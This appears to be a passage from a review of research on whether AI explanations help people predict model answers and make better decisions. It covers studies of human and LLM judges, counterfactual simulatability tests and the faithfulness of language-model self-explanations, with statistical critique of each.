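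The decision task did have such comparisons. Working alone, people were right on 46% of meals, compared with 68% when they saw the AI's answers and 74% when they saw explanations as well. The last difference is significant (p = .02), but the test treats all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people. Even with explanations, people did no better than they would have by accepting all of the AI's answers.

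These results complicate Baer and colleagues' argument that prediction is a minimum requirement. An explanation that teaches people about food might help them decide what is fatty even if they still predict the AI poorly. The argument is more convincing when an explanation can help only by showing people when to trust the AI.

### Do explanations improve two-choice decisions?

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked participants to judge either whether a person earned a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants decided with no AI, with an AI's answer, or with an AI's answer and a rule from Anchor, the method that Hase and Bansal had also tested. Each of the six groups had 50 people, and each person made 50 decisions, with feedback after each one.

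For predicting incomes, the AI's answers improved people's decisions, but adding the rule did not significantly improve them further (p = .28). For predicting reoffending, neither the answers nor the rules made a significant difference. People without the AI were right 63.7% of the time and the AI only about 69%, so its answers could help only a little. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the rules did not significantly change how often they followed it.

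Without the group that saw only the AI's answers, the rules would have looked effective on incomes, because people who saw both the rules and the answers did much better than people who saw neither. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. Judging from how much scores varied in one group, a gain of two or three points would probably not have been statistically significant.

Hase and Bansal had found that Anchor did not clearly help people predict a model's answers on the same kind of census records. The two studies therefore don't show that a rule can help people predict a model without helping them make decisions with it.

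Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive, such as food. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments to give a more general account. One experiment was on spotting fake hotel reviews and the other on judging the sentiment of a text. Explanations reliably improved decisions about the fake reviews. The reanalysis also found that tasks differ greatly in how much explanations can improve on what people manage without them. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

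### Recent studies of understanding and decisions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) still treats as unclear whether explanations improve decisions beyond the AI's answer or mainly affect people's confidence. In more recent experiments, explanations tend to add little. The medical imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answers, and 88.5% with saliency maps as well. The increase from adding saliency maps was not significant.

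Explanations written by a language model have not clearly done better. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge incomes or whether students would pass a course. All saw predictions from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), but people with neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its predictions (p = .03).

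Much of this extra reliance seems to have been on wrong predictions, which suggests that the explanations made people less discerning. That analysis was exploratory, and the flat accuracy scores do little to support it. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only 2 points. With 20 decisions per person, the study could easily have missed a change that small.

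These experiments measured decisions but not people's ability to predict the AI. A few others measured understanding alongside decisions or reliance:

- *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people understood an AI's decisions better when a language model turned a list of feature weights into a story. According to Marusich and colleagues, this did not affect how often people agreed with the AI. But the decisions were subjective, so agreement does not show whether they got better.
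- *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) gave people explanations of an AI's advice on loan applications. They understood the AI better but relied on it too much. The study measured understanding with questionnaires and by comparing the three features people considered most important with the AI's own ranking. It did not ask them to predict the AI's answers.
- *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) did include predictions. Sixty people played a search game with an AI-controlled aircraft, after reading a document about it, practising with it or getting only basic instructions. Neither their scores in the game nor their answers to three questions about what the aircraft would do differed significantly between the groups.

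The aircraft study comes closest to measuring both abilities, but with three questions it could detect only a large difference. People with basic instructions got 1.5 right on average, about what they would get by guessing between two options per question. In the game, people who had read about the aircraft or practised with it sent it to identify weapons more often, which it could do more safely than they could. Information about an AI can evidently change how people use it without measurably improving their results.

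No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the meals comparison with both a full prediction test and a decision task. The gap between understanding and good decisions therefore appears to persist, but the direct evidence for two-choice predictions still comes mainly from 2020.

A combined experiment would not be hard to design. Participants could give their own answer, see an explanation, predict the AI's answer, then see that answer and make a final decision. Researchers could then check whether the people whose predictions improve also make better decisions. They would need one group that sees no explanations and another that skips the prediction, because predicting the AI may itself make people study the explanation more closely.

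## Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain an answer in its own words. Anyone can read such an explanation, but it may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers can still test whether it helps people predict the model's answers. A participant reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question. Hase and Bansal ran this kind of test, called counterfactual simulation, on film reviews and census records, but with explanations that the model did not write itself.

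In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked people to predict the answers of GPT-4, which they called a "robot", as in the barn experiment. In one trial, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling lane. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone first made them the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

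GPT-4's explanation gave several reasons for the first answer: Oscars have a different shape and weight from pins, they exist to honour acting, and the game would probably damage them. The new condition removes only the first obstacle. A participant who thinks shape and weight decided the answer should now predict "yes", while one who thinks the purpose of an Oscar decided it should predict "no". To predict well, participants must work out which reason decided GPT-4's answer, and they may not be able to tell from a list of sensible reasons.

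The explanation is about the first question, so it cannot simply state the answer to the second. This reduces answer leakage, although an explanation can still contain facts that help with both questions.

### How the method began

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) first applied this test to explanations that language models write freely. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because it contains pork and most people in Morocco are Muslim. This explanation is reasonable and would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

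Language models wrote the follow-up questions, and online workers judged which answer each explanation implied. If they judged that it implied neither, the question did not count. On yes/no questions that require general knowledge, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the implied answer 77% to 84% of the time. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, this figure fell from 83% to 38%, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

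But nobody predicted the answers without explanations, so the score does not show how much the explanations helped. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-up questions, someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would match the models about 76% of the time, not far below the average score of 80%.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible they found the explanations. Plausibility had almost no correlation with the score (.012), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its answers easier to predict.

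### What people gained from the explanations

Hong and Roth's January 2026 study adds the missing baseline. The participants were 28 volunteers, all university students with good English, and most used language models often. They first saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Some explanations were chains of thought, which the model writes before answering, and others were post-hoc justifications, which it writes afterwards.

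For each follow-up question, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted "yes" or "no", and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided. They could not answer "I don't know". If they had no idea, they had to choose the lowest confidence rating and guess.

The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one follow-up each. The other four each changed the original in a set way, by replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding a fact, or adding an "if" condition like the one about the Oscars. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer, based on 100 predictions for each kind of follow-up in each phase.

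| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed "all", "some" or a similar word | 82% | 84% |
| Added fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key term | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Added "if" condition | 36% | 40% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points, so the true gain could be zero. Practice may also have contributed to the gain, because explanations always came in the second phase. These results are too weak to establish Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations improve people's predictions.

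People's average confidence in their predictions rose sharply after they read the explanations, from 3.21 to 4.38, although their accuracy barely changed. Hong and Roth could use the ratings to check whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. People did well when the question changed only slightly and worst when it had a new "if" condition. They scored 36% on those questions, well below chance, so they seem to have misjudged how GPT-4 handles such conditions. GPT-4 wrote these questions to reverse the correct answer, and participants may have expected its own answers to reverse too, when they often did not.

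Participants' comments on their predictions suggest how explanations can help or mislead. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but were less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not address. In one misleading case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous. These selected cases do not show how often each problem occurred.

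### Did language-model judges gain as much?

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised their scores by about 31 and 15 points respectively, averaged over explanations from three models. Unlike the human participants, the judges could leave a question unanswered, and each unanswered question counted as wrong. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by making it more likely to answer.

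The next table separates these effects for GPT-4.1 when it predicted GPT-4's answers. The table's figures are new calculations from the published results, averaged over both kinds of explanation and all seven kinds of follow-up question.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who had to guess | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, refusals counted as wrong | 55.0% | 72.3% | 17 |
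| GPT-4.1, only questions it answered | 84.1% | 86.7% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1, refusals counted as half right | 72.4% | 81.2% | 9 |

GPT-4.1 answered 65% of the questions without explanations and 82% with them. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose by about as much as people's did. That comparison may be unfair to the explanations, because the extra questions it answered were probably harder. The last row instead treats each refusal as a coin toss. The resulting gain of nine points is probably too high, since a judge forced to guess might do better than a coin. (One of the 14 published results behind these averages has an accuracy higher than the share of questions answered, which is impossible, so the averages could be off by about a point.)

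The judges probably benefited more than people, but by much less than the published gains suggest. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on only about 57% of the questions they both predicted, with or without explanations. Given their accuracies, they would agree about that often if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4.1 is therefore a poor substitute for these participants, at least on individual questions.

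Hong and Roth do not split people's scores by whether GPT-4 was right, so we cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity. They do report how often the judges repeated the model's original answer when that answer was wrong. With GPT-4's explanations, this happened 20 to 30 points less often on follow-up questions written by language models. The change was smaller on the other kinds of follow-up questions.

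They regard this as correcting the model's mistakes. In a prediction test, though, abandoning a wrong answer helps only if the model also stops giving it. A model that is wrong about one question may well make the same mistake on the next.

### Language models as substitute participants

Researchers like to use language models instead of people because the models can make thousands of predictions cheaply. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, shows how this can go wrong. Language models received 20 texts with a classifier's answers, and usually explanations, and then predicted its answers for 20 new texts. In some conditions, they received only a description of the task before predicting. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts.

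On film reviews, the stand-ins mostly classified the sentiment on their own instead of predicting the classifier's answers, which is the machine equivalent of belief projection. Even with only a task description, their predictions matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. They matched the classifier's answers only 45% to 53% of the time, which is about chance.

When the classifier is usually right, such a stand-in can score well even if the explanation is useless. Two of Hase and Bansal's controls reveal this problem. In one, the stand-in predicts without explanations and does just as well. In the other, half of the classifier's answers in the sample are wrong, and the stand-in's score falls to about 50%.

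With these controls in place, explanations typically raised the scores of three of the four stand-ins by only one to three points. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations. The researchers also explicitly told one stand-in to reproduce the classifier's answers even when it disagreed with them, which generally lowered its scores.

The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the average score. One classifier sorted short biographies by profession, such as dentist, physician or surgeon. One method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". The second description is more informative, but the average score was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations helped most when a stand-in could not easily solve the task on its own, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

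Stronger models might make better use of explanations. The study also had no human participants, so it shows that a language model can bypass an explanation, but not how often people do.

### Word lists or written reasoning?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth's second study, from June 2026, compares lists of important words with models' own written explanations. Three small language models answered questions about short encyclopedia passages. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions and had no human participants.

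Hong and Roth looked for the important words and sentences by changing parts of each passage and measuring how this affected the model's answer. The answers were short phrases rather than "yes" or "no", and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly. The table shows the gain over predictions made without explanations, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
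|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Both, rewritten more fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc justification | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single-word explanations were useless. For example, when a model answered that Arthur Woolf patented a certain engine, the explanation named "Arthur" as the most important word. This reveals almost nothing about how the model will answer another question. Listing three words instead of one hardly helped.

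The large gains from sentences and chains of thought could come simply from telling the judge what was in the passage, rather than from giving it better insight into the model. The judge's instructions contained the questions, the first answer and sometimes an explanation, but not the passage. In one case, the judge had to predict a model's answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it guessed 1890. The chain of thought mentioned that the passage discussed only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

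Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. The average gain was 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 when the reasoning came from the model being predicted. About nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on using that model's own reasoning. Randomly chosen sentences helped much less than the most important ones (4.5 points against 16.9 for Llama 3), so it mattered which part of the passage the judge saw. Showing the judge the whole passage in both conditions would better test whether explanations reveal anything about the model.

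*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model's own explanations contain information specific to that model. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on descriptions of people such as patients or employees. Five other language models tried to predict each model's answer when up to two details of a description changed. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

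Those gains depend partly on how much room for improvement there is, so Mayne and colleagues also calculate

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalized gains were between 11% and 37%. The same formula gives about 5% for the people in the January study, although the tasks were very different. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

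Some explanations were badly misleading. Between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

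These encouraging results suggest that a capable reader could learn from an explanation. We don't yet know whether people would, because all the predictors were language models. The January study is the only recent one here that had people predict a language model's answers both with and without its explanations, and the benefit was small and uncertain. It also tested explanations from GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models.

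### When there is no single answer to predict

ResNet-50 gives a photograph the same label every time, but a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the model's explanations can change too, and that asking for an explanation can affect the answer. Variation in the answers limits how well anyone can predict them. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, someone who knows this and predicts "yes" will still be wrong on one run in five. Researchers could measure this limit by asking the model each question several times.

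Longer outputs raise a further problem, because a prediction can be useful without matching the output exactly. Suppose a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics. A reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony but cannot predict its wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore replace the right-or-wrong score with a proportion:

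score = points from the explanation that appear in the new output / all points in the explanation

A language model split each explanation into separate points and wrote new inputs to which the points should apply. Student annotators then checked whether each point appeared in the new output. For news summaries, the average score was 0.81 with chains of thought and 0.89 with post-hoc explanations. For medical suggestions, the scores were 0.51 and 0.59. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe a general skill, such as summarizing, better than decisions that depend on detailed knowledge.

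The medical results are less reliable, because the language model split only 57% of those explanations correctly and only 52 of the 90 new inputs were suitable. The high scores for summaries are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event even if they had read no explanation.

More importantly, the annotators only checked whether the model's outputs were consistent with its explanations, and made no predictions themselves. Explanations must be consistent with the outputs to help people, but that consistency does not show that they do help.

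Chen and colleagues suggested a way to keep people's predictions in the test. Participants would read an explanation, see the model's real output for a new input mixed in with several fakes, and try to pick the real one. The fakes would have to conflict with the explanation, for example by leaving out the key event. With one real output and one fake, this would be a two-alternative forced choice test in the strict sense.
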